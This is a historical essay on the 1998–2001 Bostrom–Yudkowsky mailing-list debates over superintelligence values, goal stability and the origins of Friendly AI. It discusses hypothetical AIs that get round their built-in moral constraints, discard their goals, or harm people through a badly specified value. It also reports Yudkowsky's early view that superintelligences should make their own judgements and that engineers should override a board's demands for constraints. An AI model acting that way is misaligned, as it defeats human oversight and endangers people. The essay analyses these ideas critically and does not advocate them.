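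Yudkowsky's derivation made finding out what matters the only goal, because it started from complete ignorance of everything else. But someone who is 90 per cent sure that killing people is bad is sure enough to act on it, and so already has a second goal to weigh against the first.

Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom really meant that people should hurry, given that 150,000 people die every day. At that rate, about 55 million people would die during a year's delay, or roughly 0.9 per cent of the six billion then alive. Bostrom's example stipulated that delay would dramatically improve the chance of surviving the Singularity. Counting only people then alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if the improvement exceeded about one percentage point plus whatever risk of war or disaster the extra year brought.

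Bostrom had also anticipated the reply that our wish to survive is an accident of evolution. He wrote that the laws of physics may be arbitrary too, but they are still real. He also argued that "good" is a word in a human language, so its meaning may well have something to do with human concerns. Yudkowsky feared that human morality might be wrong, which would be worse than arbitrary. He rewrote Bostrom's paragraph as the speech of someone defending the flat Earth five hundred years ago, replacing "morality" with "reality".

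The parody works only if everyone can be wrong about morality at once, as they can about the shape of the Earth. Yudkowsky assumed this was possible, but Bostrom did not have to make that assumption. A week later Bostrom told Dubrovsky that he was not claiming that objective ethical truths exist. He was fairly confident that torture is wrong partly because English speakers use the word "wrong" for such acts.

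### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Yudkowsky didn't think the builders of a superintelligence needed to weigh human survival at all. He argued that a superintelligence would save the people now alive if that really was the moral thing to do, and would rightly ignore the reasoning for saving them if it was mistaken. He acknowledged that humanity would have "a REAL problem" if superintelligences did not follow morality. He could think of no way to find out whether they would except to build one, which might kill everyone if the result was bad.

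Bostrom's next message, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply of 6 December, addressed this case. Bostrom wrote that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he did not see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but whether it was motivated to act on that knowledge was "a different question". He concluded that the builders should give superintelligences strong moral drives and link those drives to a moral system that places great value on human survival.

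Bostrom was denying motivational internalism, the view that anyone who knows what is right will be motivated to do it. The optimistic argument depended on this premise, but Bostrom thought a superintelligence could be like a man who knows he should return a wallet and keeps it. His evidence was weak, since an internalist can say that clever villains do not truly see that they are doing wrong. But Yudkowsky was proposing to risk the human species on internalism, so Bostrom only needed to cast doubt on it.

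Yudkowsky never argued for the premise in this exchange. In January 1999 he told another list member, Keith Elis, that by "objective morality" he meant an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals "and which motivates superintelligences". This definition guarantees that objective morality would motivate superintelligences if it existed, but makes its existence less certain. He had already told Hal Finney that he hoped it existed. He later gave up the premise. A list of the claims behind his warnings about AI, which the economist Bryan Caplan has answered, includes "moral internalism is false".

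### The badly defined "human"

Yudkowsky called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the programmers chose the wrong values, or if the values they built in conflicted with the ones the AI discovered. He wrote that he would want to be as far away as the Magellanic Clouds, because the AI might try to remove the source of the conflict.

Yudkowsky then asked Bostrom to define "human". He described a scenario in which programmers tell an AI to place a large value on human survival but define "human" too rigidly. The AI keeps everyone who fits the definition alive for "billions and trillions and googolplexes of years". It forbids them to upload their minds to computers or make any change that would relieve their boredom, and they go on screaming long after their minds have burned out. Yudkowsky said he would prefer a quick death.

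In this example the AI does what its programmers asked for, without malice, stupidity or any wish for power. The disaster happens because what the programmers wrote differed from what they wanted. Yudkowsky therefore understood in 1998 that it is hard to state human values in a form that a powerful machine can safely pursue. This difficulty became a main reason for his later pessimism.

He said he was worried about more than this one definition. As an AI redesigns itself, any error in its first formulation will either cancel out or grow. An error that halves at each redesign falls below a millionth of its original size after twenty redesigns, while one that grows by half each time becomes more than 3,000 times as large. Yudkowsky expected errors in imposed values to grow. People would then end up in a hell beyond anyone's imagination or, if they were lucky, among "twisted, insane genies obeying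 every order".

He allowed a 1 per cent chance that imposed values could bring people to "paradise" rather than extermination. Even then, people would have to give up raising their intelligence or accept the same restraints on their own minds. He thought the difficulty of making such restraints last in humans would cut the chance by another factor of a hundred, to one in ten thousand. He did not explain how he arrived at either figure.

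Yudkowsky therefore concluded that programmers should have the AI "seek out *correct* answers" and leave the answers themselves open. He took the difficulty of writing down human values as a reason to write down none. But errors can cancel out only if something keeps correcting the AI, and he relied on moral truth for that correction. If there is no moral truth, or if the AI can recognize it without caring about it, the same difficulty is a reason to be afraid of building the AI at all.

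### Bostrom's repair

On 7 December Bostrom (1998) divided the job into two steps. The builders would first define a moral system that values human survival and people's gradual change into something more than human, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He did not think the definition had to be perfect, because a superintelligence could work out whatever moral system people have, even if it exists only in how they use words such as "good" and "right". It could also understand how they meant the system to apply to particular cases.

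This answers the example of the rigid definition well, since a machine able to redesign itself could surely tell that its makers did not want to scream for eternity. But by Bostrom's own distinction, knowing what they wanted does not make the machine care about it. The caring has to come from the second step, which the programmers must take while the AI is still too simple to understand a phrase like "what your creators meant". If they get it slightly wrong, the finished superintelligence will understand the mistake but have no desire to correct it.

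Yudkowsky's design has the same weakness, though Bostrom did not pursue it. A programmer still has to give the machine the aim of seeking correct answers, and can get that wrong.

Asked what would happen if the builders chose the wrong values, he replied, "Then possibly we're fucked." He thought the risk of an eternal hell was slim and that smart safeguards could reduce it further. For instance, the moral system could include a clause that lets humans or their descendants overrule its other laws by democratic vote, so that the AI couldn't hold people to a rule they all hated. But the AI would need a definition of "human" and "descendant" to decide who could vote, and a bad definition of "human" would corrupt this safeguard too.

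The two also disagreed about whether anyone could influence the outcome. Yudkowsky had compared the Singularity to a "three-billion-ton truck" that people could not stop, though they could get run over trying to slow it down. Bostrom wanted to climb aboard before it picked up speed and get into the driver's seat. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday about how to control a superintelligence.

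### Would it be wrong to make sure of kindness?

Bostrom had added that people would want superintelligences to be kind to humans whether or not this was moral. Yudkowsky disagreed strongly. Two days earlier, he had declined to say that he knew torture was wrong. He now put ensuring such kindness, moral or not, on a level with torturing children to death, but was far more certain that it was evil.

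He assumed that a superintelligence would always find out what is right and do it. If so, it would be unkind only when unkindness was right, and a guarantee of kindness could change its behavior only by forcing it to do wrong. The argument fails if a machine can know what is right without caring, because it may then be unkind when kindness is right, and the guarantee would make it behave better.

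Bostrom replied that even if putting a premium on human survival was slightly immoral, people should do it because they want to survive, and that he would not vote for a policy of martyrdom. He also offered an argument that Yudkowsky could accept without sharing Bostrom's values. He argued that protecting humans was a wise "moral insurance policy". A few humans who refused to upload might waste some resources, but the universe has plenty. If human life turned out to have great moral value, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

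The insurance has little downside if the protection works as intended, but if it goes wrong in the way Yudkowsky described, people suffer an eternity of torment. Bostrom is still right that someone who is unsure whether human life matters has a reason to keep it, but his argument depends on his confidence that builders can avoid the bad definitions.

### The programmers' objection

Others on the list thought Bostrom was asking for something no programmer could deliver. When list member John Clark argued that nobody can secure a machine far more intelligent than they are, Bostrom answered, "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police." He wanted to choose superintelligences' values so that they would have no wish to hurt anyone, rather than restrain them against their will.

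Billy Brown, writing as a programmer, told the philosophers to trust programmers on questions of programming. He argued that a self-improving AI would start with at least several hundred thousand lines of self-modifying code, when people could not write even small programs that didn't change without bugs. If the moral part of the program stayed the same while the rest changed, it would eventually break, or the AI would get around it. If it changed too, nobody could predict what it would become. Brown thought people could only teach the AI to work out its own rules and hope that these required it to be nice to others. Yudkowsky had greeted an earlier message from him with "Hallelujah, I finally found someone sane!"

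Brown's objection also counts against his own proposal, because the code that works out moral rules can break or drift too. He had given a reason to expect trouble from any self-improving AI, regardless of who chose its values.

Robin Hanson suggested that people could do a little more by creating many different AIs, watching how they treated each other in contained environments, and repeatedly selecting the ones whose behaviour seemed moral. Once that behaviour looked stable, they could release the AIs into the world. He acknowledged that evolutionary pressures would act on the AIs again after release, and that they would probably stay moral only if the world was full of other moral creatures who rewarded them for it.

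### Can a mind decide to change what it most wants?

The argument resumed in February 1999, when the list discussed an FAQ that proposed giving posthumans, beings far beyond the human level, a moral code. Brown called this mind control. Bostrom answered that parents constantly shape their children's values and have a duty to do so. He argued that changing an existing person's values against his will violates his rights, but choosing the values of a mind that does not yet exist violates nobody's, because it only settles which of several possible persons will come into being. He thought that creating posthumans without shaping their values would be like giving nuclear weapons to a super-clever but "peevish and egomaniac toddler".

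Brown also doubted that posthumans would accept their programmed code forever. Bostrom replied that a being with a fundamental value by definition does not want to change it, so it would not look for a way around it. People do not try to abolish their survival instinct just because they know evolution gave it to them.

Yudkowsky replied within an hour and a half that he was trying to do exactly that. He argued that his survival instinct was a product of evolution, so it was unlikely to match the right thing to do. He claimed to have a formal result showing that certain lines of logic lead a reasoning system to new goals, whatever goals it starts with. He compared this to a heat engine, which runs on a difference in temperature. A mind could run on a difference in how likely it thinks outcomes are to be good. If it thinks joy is more likely to be good than pain, for example, it will choose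 joy.

The comparison shows how a mind that wants to do good could act on uncertain beliefs about what is good, but a mind that wants something else can hold the same beliefs and not act on them. Yudkowsky's effort to overcome his survival instinct fits Bostrom's account, because he was giving up one desire for the sake of another that he ranked higher.

On 28 February Yudkowsky offered his own life as a counterexample. His fundamental values had changed from "eat and sleep and survive" to "serve humanity", then to "bring about a Singularity", and finally to "do what is right". He added that people switch their fundamental values every time they change religion. Bostrom replied that values can change without anyone rationally choosing the change, as they do at puberty. He also argued that a value someone calls fundamental may be more like an official policy than what actually drives them.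 Finally, he said that people whose values conflict may have to settle on a weighted mixture, which shows that none of the original values was fundamental.

Yudkowsky suspected that fundamental values were just "whatever values don't change", and he asked for a definition in terms of the parts of a mind. He had a point, because if any value that changes is ruled not to have been fundamental, no example could count against Bostrom's claim.

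Bostrom described to Yudkowsky an imaginary robot called RatioBot, which exists on a computer screen and has two parts. One is a long list of every possible state of the screen, with a number giving the value of each. The other simulates every sequence of actions up to ten moves ahead, looks up the resulting states on the list, and carries out the sequence that leads to the highest number. A later model, RatioBotII, has a third part that plans further ahead and sets subgoals. The subgoals can change with circumstances, but they all serve the fundamental values on the list.

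The RatioBot example supports Bostrom's claim without relying on a definition. Suppose the list gives 10 to a blue screen and 2 to a red one, and the robot gains the ability to edit the list. It predicts that if it swapped the two numbers, it would then turn the screen red, which is worth 2 on its current list. If it leaves the list alone, it will turn the screen blue and get 10, so it leaves the list alone. Bostrom did not make this argument himself. He did allow an exception to his rule, which he called the "mind-scan" situation, presumably a case in which others can read an agent's values and treat it better or worse because of them. For example, RatioBot would edit its list if a neighbour offered in return a screen worth 20 by the current list.

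Yudkowsky objected that human minds do not work like that. He said that people have fixed, inborn desires but can override them with purposes. In his view, a purpose is a proposition like any other, and a person can drop it if they find it is untrue. Bostrom had listed his own values as wanting everyone to have the chance to be healthy and happy, to live as long as they liked, and to grow into new kinds of beings. Yudkowsky asked whether he thought these values were true. "I don't understand that sentence," Bostrom replied. When Yudkowsky asked whether they were better than other values, Bostrom asked, "Better for what?", but added that they were morally far superior to Hitler's.

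Bostrom agreed that humans are not RatioBots, but the question was what kinds of mind people could build. A machine like RatioBot needs no opinion about whether its list is true. Yudkowsky wrote that he was describing humans and that how an AI must work was a separate matter. He nonetheless predicted that any facts, goals and methods of reasoning people programmed into an AI would be "WRONG" and would eventually be replaced by the AI.

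Bostrom also thought that "do what is right" came close to "do what is the best thing to do", which tells an agent nothing. Yudkowsky answered that the rule could change what he did, because he would give up on the Singularity if he came to think it was wrong. That is true for a person who already has ideas about right and wrong, but a machine with a blank slate would have nothing to check its plans against.

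### Does an intelligent system need goals at all?

During this argument, Yudkowsky changed his mind about how an AI would work. On 25 February he announced that superintelligences "probably don't have goal systems, period". He argued that an AI's choices follow from its reasoning, so they change as it learns, even if only "in the third decimal place". He considered a perfectly constant goal system an illusion. He said that his points held even if morality was subjective.

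Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action, so anything that behaves intelligently must have goals. He thought Yudkowsky was confusing goals with emotions. A shrewd military commander may feel nothing, but he has to know he is trying to defeat the enemy.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky used "goal" to mean different things. Yudkowsky meant a separate component that stores the AI's objectives, and he was right that a mind could do without one. An old mechanical thermostat contains no written statement that the room should be at 20 degrees, but it keeps the room at that temperature. Bostrom meant the outcome towards which a system steers. A superintelligence without the separate component would still steer towards some outcome, and the danger to humans lies in what that outcome is.

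### Two machines that redesign themselves

Three hours after announcing that goal systems were unnecessary, Yudkowsky used that idea in *Comparative AI disasters* to test Bostrom's approach against his own. The joy machine in the post is the AI he imagined Bostrom building, with a goal taken from the philosopher David Pearce. Yudkowsky's own machine has an interim goal system. To make the comparison fair, he set it to prefer pleasure to pain to the extent that pleasure is more likely to be good.

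Both machines also have precautions, such as "You are fallible" and "Don't harm humans". In Yudkowsky's AI these are probable rules with reasons attached, while in Bostrom's they are absolute certainties, additional built-in goals, or special pieces of code.

Then each AI discovers that a goal is a way of storing the result of earlier reasoning. A chess player tries to control the centre of the board because long analysis has shown that it usually helps, and the goal saves him from repeating the analysis at every move. Both AIs decide that their goal system is a clumsy way to store such results and replace it with a better one.

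Yudkowsky's AI can rewrite its chain of reasons in the new system before it switches over, and it shuts down if it forgets to. Bostrom's AI may discard its unexplained goal but keep running if some of its built-in commands survive. It may then put together new goals from general knowledge that nobody designed for that purpose, and "Lord knows" what it will do.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that, besides spreading goals through everything the AI knows, programmers should build them from simple parts that have reasons behind them and avoid giving them special treatment that a new architecture might not support. He conceded that if either man had done his job properly, both AIs would have urgently asked for advice before changing their goals.

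Yudkowsky treats two different events as one in his account of the joy machine. A machine may lose a goal by accident, through a mistake in moving it to a new system, or drop the goal on purpose after judging it arbitrary. The accident is a real danger, and Yudkowsky's remedies make sense for it. But an AI that wants only joy has no reason to act on the judgement that its goal is arbitrary. Bostrom had asked "Improve according to what standard?" when Brown warned that an AI would one day improve its own goal system.

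It is also doubtful that Yudkowsky's AI would keep its goal in the sense that matters to the people living with it. Suppose it starts out thinking there is a 60 per cent chance that pleasure is good and a 20 per cent chance that pain is, so it promotes pleasure. If years of research lead it to revise these figures to 30 and 45 per cent, it will promote pain instead. Its rule against harming humans also lasts only as long as it believes the reasons for the rule. Yudkowsky counted this as success, because the machine would be correcting an error. Anyone who doubts that the machine's research leads to moral truth will think it has failed to keep its goal.

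### Where they stood in March 1999

Neither man had worked out how to put the right values into an AI. Brown had pointed out that a machine needs a definition of "harm" as well as "human", and that an AI might start from "harming humans is wrong", conclude that killing cows is murder, and blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. Bostrom thought that builders could easily avoid this by making a superintelligence want to interpret its values as its creators intended. He expected the problem to be easier with a superintelligence, because people could state the values in ordinary language. For machines of roughly human ability, he relied on confinement and close monitoring.

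Bostrom and Yudkowsky had not combined their insights either. Bostrom saw that a superintelligence might know what people value and not care, but he thought sufficiently careful builders could make it care. Yudkowsky saw how badly an attempt to specify values could go, but he trusted the machine to find better ones. Anyone who accepts both insights has to expect disaster unless the builders first solve a problem that nobody in 1999 knew how to solve.

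Brown could not imagine a superintelligence caring about something as prosaic as its supply of atoms. Bostrom asked why not. If it was even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, everyone could die, unless its makers had been wise enough to make it ethical. On this view, a machine could kill people without hating them. Brown replied that a mind running a trillion times faster than ours would find moving matter unbearably slow, and would probably leave for somewhere more suitable, such as the surface of a neutron star. But a machine that left could still have other machines use what it left behind. Bostrom came close to explaining why machines with very different goals would all want resources, but his remark was only two sentences long and gave no general account.

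Yudkowsky told Bostrom that he had no intention of letting "selfish, badly programmed" machines below human level wipe people out, since people might have intrinsic moral value. When Bostrom asked whether he felt the same about machines above human level, Yudkowsky replied that he did not, and was "content to let transhumans make their own judgements". He would oppose any attempt to exterminate humanity, but he thought that a mind intelligent enough to do it without risk of a horrible mistake could do it in spite of him.

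By late March, Yudkowsky was arguing for speed mainly because he feared what would happen otherwise. He gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving, according to a message that another list member, den Otter, quoted. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to reach superintelligence, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He told den Otter that "almost regardless" of how likely AI was to be hostile, people had a better chance of getting what they wanted if they built it as fast as possible.

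This argument doesn't depend on moral realism or internalism. If people will almost certainly die without a superintelligence, even a small chance that it is friendly improves their odds. But Bostrom wanted to use whatever time there was to make a friendly superintelligence more likely, and had never proposed doing without one. His approach is worth taking only if the way people build a superintelligence affects what it ultimately wants. Yudkowsky granted that "everyone else" had to ask whether it did, but he himself expected that any sufficiently intelligent mind would arrive at the same truth, whatever ideas it started with.

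## 1999–2000: An institute founded to speed up AI, and its founder's first doubt

By early 1999 Yudkowsky had an argument for building superintelligence quickly but no plan for doing it. In March he started a mailing list for people he called Singularitarians, who wanted to bring about the Singularity as well as discuss it. The list's charter, which Yudkowsky (1999) posted in *LIST*, promised to pool "the resources of time, brains, influence, and money". Before dawn on 28 April he wrote in his notes that he might be able to map out the whole route. He had been designing a programming language, and he suddenly saw how it could lead to software that improves its own code.

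In June 1999 Yudkowsky told the Extropians that he had started writing down the route to the Singularity, and that Singularitarians treat as goals what futurists see as possibilities. By September he was asking, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, how two existing nonprofits, the Extropy Institute and the nanotechnology-minded Foresight Institute, had found their first funders. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki, members of the Singularitarian list first heard of his document that month, under the title *Creating the Singularity*. He released it on 1 January 2000 as *The Plan to Singularity*.

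### A plan to beat nanotechnology by 2010

In the plan, Yudkowsky (2000) estimated that, at the world's current pace, nanotechnology would arrive by about 2010, AI by 2020 and the transfer of human minds to computers by 2040. He thought nanotechnology would soon lead to a war that might kill everyone, so AI had to come ten years early, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. The thirty-year gap between nanotechnology and mind transfer was too large to close.

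He compared possible actions by their effect on the odds. In his example, one action leads to a 30 per cent chance of nanotechnological war and a 50 per cent chance of a Singularity, while another leads to a 20 per cent chance of war and a 45 per cent chance of a Singularity. If a Singularity is worth 100 and war −100 (values added here for illustration), the first action scores 50 − 30 = 20 and the second 45 − 20 = 25, so the second is better even though it makes a Singularity less likely.

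The calculation gives every Singularity the same value, whatever the superintelligence does afterwards. "I don't think we can afford to be picky, at all," he wrote about the kind of Singularity people would get. But if half of all Singularities killed everyone and were as bad as the war, their average value would be zero, and making a Singularity more likely would be worthwhile only as a way to prevent the war.

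Yudkowsky did not think a small private team could write an AI in time, so he wanted to create an industry that would do most of the work. The institute would publish a programming language called Flare and an AI framework called Aicore as open-source software, free for anyone to use and change. Companies would adopt them because they would make ordinary programs cheaper to write and debug, and thousands of outside programmers would add to them. Later versions would understand programs in any language, including their own code, and would share what they learned over the internet. The institute would turn the best version into a seed AI called Elisson and quietly rent a supercomputer to run it on.

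Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it. It would then develop nanotechnology in a basement laboratory, probably within a couple of days, and its microscopic machines would multiply in secret until they could disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. In August 1999 he had assured the Extropians that it would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". In *The next 100 months*, a post from that October, he imagined the institute borrowing the world's spare computing power in July 2007 to test an AI, and issuing a press release full of jargon that never mentioned the Singularity. Before he published the plan, he dropped the idea of running the AI across the internet because he thought it would attract protesters and regulators.

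Yudkowsky later called the scheme an "open-source AI Manhattan Project". The plan cites a joke by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that it now needed only 0.3 Manhattan projects and one Drexler, and he wanted to be the Drexler. He thought about $100,000 would be enough to start with two programmers, and $300,000 would fund them for three years. With $100 million to $1 billion or more, he wrote, the institute should definitely reach the Singularity, and might do so before the war.

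The plan included an interim goal system and other precautions in the later versions of Aicore. But Yudkowsky worried more about people interfering with the AI's goals. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the engineers tell the board of directors that the AI is ready to run, and the board loses its nerve and demands "unworkable Asimov Laws". He wanted whoever knew most about the AI to decide how to program it. Such a person was unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", he wrote, "and that's enough for me". The engineers' contracts would let them resign together and take the code to a new institute. He thought that leaving the seed AI alone was one of the risks a mature person has to accept.

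### Shared motives

On the same day, Yudkowsky (2000) published *The Singularitarian Principles*, which defined a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to do so. The principle of Globalism required Singularitarians to be willing to share everyone else's fate. They could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity, provided they accepted that it would exterminate them too.

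He went further under the heading of Solidarity, writing that even if people somehow knew that any superintelligence would kill them all, building one might still be "a goal that all of humanity could share". He thought dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war. He much preferred what he called Apotheosis, a future of endless growth for every human being, but he refused to hope for it if it went against the ultimate good.

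Another principle, Independence, concerned money. Alice has a million dollars, Bob has a plan and Carol can write AI programs, so Alice gives Bob the money and he hires Carol. Yudkowsky denied that Bob owed Alice gratitude or that Carol owed Bob obedience, because each was pursuing the same personal goal and using the others to reach it. This seems fair as long as all three want the same thing, but it leaves open what Bob owes Alice if she also wants something, such as her own survival, that his plan does not provide.

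### Bill Joy's call to stop

In April 2000 *Wired* published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which for him included machines more intelligent than people. He warned that the products of these technologies might copy themselves, and that small groups could use the technologies without the rare materials and large factories that nuclear weapons require. He called for "relinquishment", meaning that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies and give up pursuing some kinds of knowledge. He thought inspections could enforce this, though not easily.

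Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology at least as much as Joy did. In the *Principles* he wrote that it would "inevitably lead to a planetwide and very short war". But he opposed any attempt to ban or regulate it, and he gave four reasons under the heading of Nonsuppression:

- If the democracies stopped, rogue states or terrorists would develop the technology instead. He favoured preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought that refusing to develop them could have handed the Second World War to Hitler.
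- Some technology enthusiasts placed their hopes in nanotechnology and expected AI to exterminate humanity, while he believed roughly the reverse. If each side tried to suppress the other's work, both would lose, and people with less foresight would take over.
- A campaign to regulate nanotechnology would end in a law that covered AI as well.
- He could not presume to know better than the developers. For all he knew, AI hardware would depend on nanotechnology.

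The *Principles* do not name Joy, and Yudkowsky published their first version three months before Joy's essay. Eight years later, in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalled falling back on "the standard arguments against 'relinquishment'" when he should have been rethinking his own strategy. He still considered those arguments more or less correct about what government regulation would do.

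These arguments show at most that a ban would fail, and give no reason to think AI is safer than the other technologies on Joy's list. Yudkowsky's reason for thinking so came from his view of intelligence. He wrote that sooner or later someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and "at least intelligence can have conscience". His appeal to modesty also weakens his own case, because anyone too unsure of the future to ban a technology might also hesitate to give one control of the world.

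### The Singularity Institute

On 27 July 2000, Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (soon to be Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky incorporated the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence as a nonprofit in Georgia. It stayed in the Atlanta area until 2005. Two months after the founding, Goertzel traced it to discussions on the Singularitarian list. In the plan, Yudkowsky had written that he was "extremely reluctant" to act as founder and hoped to find someone with more charisma and a talent for organisation. He became the institute's research fellow.

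Within five weeks Yudkowsky marked large parts of the plan as obsolete. The institute would no longer try to create an AI industry or develop its program in the open. Instead, a private team would build the seed AI in three stages. In a note added to the plan, he explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. The note does not mention danger. This does not quite fit his 2008 account, in which giving up the open-source project is the one change of strategy he credits himself with making after he realised that AI could be dangerous.

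The institute's first recorded mission, in its tax return for 2000, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly", with a capital F, was Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to have and keep goals that are good for humanity. But organisations normally fill in such a return after the year has ended, so the wording may reflect what the founders thought in 2001. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that it was studying "goal architectures for benevolence", among other subjects, and starting to promote Friendly AI to other AI projects.

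Yudkowsky was discussing Friendly AI on the Extropians list by September 2000, so the idea dates back at least to the institute's first two months. The founders may already have had it when they started the institute in July. But the plan that led to the institute had treated outside demands about the AI's values as a threat to guard against, and Yudkowsky had since become convinced that he had to choose some values himself.

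### What if people want to live anyway?

In his 2008 essay *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled that in 2000 he was still persuaded by the expected-utility argument that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right. He especially valued its implication that nobody on Earth had a justified reason to fight over the Singularity. He hated the thought of winning such a fight just because his side had got there first.

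Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them "even if life is meaningless". Under his theory, if life is meaningless then nothing is right, including respecting their wishes. But those people already have their preferences, whether or not life has meaning, so they have a reason now to oppose Yudkowsky's project and support a rival that would protect them. The resulting dispute could delay or prevent the Singularity even if life does have meaning, which was the case he cared about.

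This reasoning leaves the old argument standing. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, V the value of a successful Singularity if it does, and s the chance that the project succeeds. The meaningless case still contributes nothing, so:

EU = p × s × V

Suppose p is 0.5, V is 100, and a promise to protect people in the meaningless case wins enough support to raise s from 0.2 to 0.3. The project's expected utility then rises from 10 to 15, so even someone who thinks nothing in a meaningless universe is good or bad has a reason to plan for one.

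That is probably why Yudkowsky could take the thought seriously even though he had resisted Bostrom and Fabulich. They had asked him to accept that a superintelligence might do something terrible without making any mistake. The new thought required only an additional precaution, so he could accept it without admitting that he had been wrong. He saw the problem as a small gap in an otherwise complete theory, and as a perfectionist he wanted to fix it.

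He was also thinking of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. Yudkowsky did not want to "taint the ethics of our cooperation", and felt that people who help you out of altruism should really be doing what they think they are doing. This is a warmer view of donors than the one in the *Principles*, where Alice and Bob owe each other nothing. It also addresses a problem missing from that example, since Atkins could not count on the project to serve his goals if it might kill him regardless of his wish to live.

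Atkins might never have found out, but Yudkowsky recalled considering this only as something a villain would think. He also had a reason to favor honesty, since people are poor liars and somebody might invent a reliable lie detector before the Singularity. He could have told himself that the world had no time for the problem, or that nobody could solve it, but he had only just thought of it and did not yet know that it was hard.

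### Writing a morality into a machine

In practical terms, the meaningless case was the one in which superintelligences do not get their motives from pure logic. The programmers would then have to supply the motives, and Yudkowsky needed to work out how. His earlier design had told the AI to look for whatever was right, so he had never had to describe the right answer in a form a computer could use.

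He already knew of some mistakes to avoid. He did not believe that one moral principle would be enough, and he knew that naming a symbol in a program does not give it meaning. In LISP, a language that AI researchers often used, a programmer can call a symbol HAPPINESS and write rules about it, but the program behaves the same way if the programmer renames it G17. The program learns something about happiness only if the programmer also connects the symbol to happy and unhappy people in the world.

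Yudkowsky had raised a similar difficulty with Bostrom in 1998, when he described an AI that preserves people forever under a bad definition of "human". He used it then to argue for building in no values at all. But a fallback morality had to have some content, so he now had to solve this difficulty.

In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky concluded that his reasons for starting this work did not matter. "Actions screen off justifications," he wrote, meaning that once you know what someone practised, learning why they practised it tells you nothing more about how good they became. Under his earlier arguments, he had not needed to work out the details of an AI's morality, so he had gained no skill at it. His new argument led him to try, and morality slowly became less mysterious to him.

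His point about skill is convincing, but his reason for starting did affect what he did with the results. He had taken up the problem as insurance against an unlikely case, so he could work on it full-time without asking whether the rest of the plan still made sense.

### The change as it appears in the posts of 2000

Yudkowsky wrote his account eight years later, to teach a lesson about perfectionism, so it could be tidier than the events. But one of his posts from September 2000 supports its central point. He wrote that, unlike two years earlier, he now believed programmers could give the AI default goals for use "in the event that there is no 'meaning of life'". The later essay describes the fallback morality in almost the same terms. If he was also right that Atkins was already funding the institute when the doubt came to him, it probably came between late July and the end of September,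 soon after the founding.

He expected interim goals to emerge in the AI as well, and planned to combine both kinds into a coherent whole, as he believed he had done in his own mind. He wrote that he was confident he could create a Friendly AI mainly because the goal system he hoped to build resembled his own. This is a weak reason, because he might have been wrong about his own mind, and a machine could reason the same way from different values.

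In another post that month, Yudkowsky argued that if each version of a self-redesigning AI takes its motives only from the version before, errors build up, as in a photocopy of a photocopy. He suggested defining the motives by pointing to what he called "Friendly Space", so that even an early AI would know that a motive can be "wrong". A superintelligence would eventually understand this space clearly and choose a good place within it. In 1998 he had relied on moral truth to correct an AI's mistakes. Friendly Space would correct them even if there was no moral truth, but only if the programmers pointed the AI at the right target.

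In October Yudkowsky was discussing the subject with Goertzel on SL4, a mailing list that had opened in February for people comfortable with the most extreme ideas about the future. Goertzel seemed to expect a Friendly AI to become more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely and wanted to convince him. Failing that, he hoped Goertzel would agree to "overdesign" for it. An AI that is safe during a rapid rise should also be safe during a slow one, so builders unsure which to expect can prepare for the more dangerous case.

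Yudkowsky made his plainest admission on 6 November, when he told a list member called Spike that he used to be "somewhat cavalier about the issue of Friendly AI". He said he had assumed by default that morality was objective, but had since got over this and could now describe everything about Friendliness in terms of cause and effect. In 2008, however, he recalled that in 2001 he had still not admitted that his old view was mistaken in any important way.

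Both may be true. By the end of 2000 he seems to have stopped relying on moral truth in his designs, but still believed that a superintelligence would probably find it. In the text of the *Principles* that he revised in April 2001, he wrote that he had once been sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and added in brackets, "probably true". He was less sure that a super-ethical mind would be kind, and said that the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated".

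In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, Yudkowsky explained why such a large error could look so small. Because he had a fallback, he could admit a 10 per cent chance that his old view was wrong, and later 20 per cent, without feeling that the whole project was lost. After each small change he adjusted his arguments but kept the strategy. In hindsight, he thought he should have started over, because he had chosen the strategy when he saw no danger in any step towards superintelligence. In 2001 he still wanted the institute to start writing code as soon as it had enough money.

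## 2001: The first detailed design for an AI meant to stay benevolent

Within a year, Yudkowsky expanded the fallback morality he had begun as a precaution into a nearly book-length design. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out how to build an AI that would stay good for people however intelligent it became. The institute released the document on 15 June 2001, after circulating several drafts. It opened with endorsements from Drexler and from Goertzel, who called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

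Yudkowsky defined a Friendly AI as one whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, from the time it can make plans in the real world until long after it has surpassed its makers. He ruled out any method that depended on keeping the AI stupid or deceiving it, because such methods would fail as it became more intelligent.

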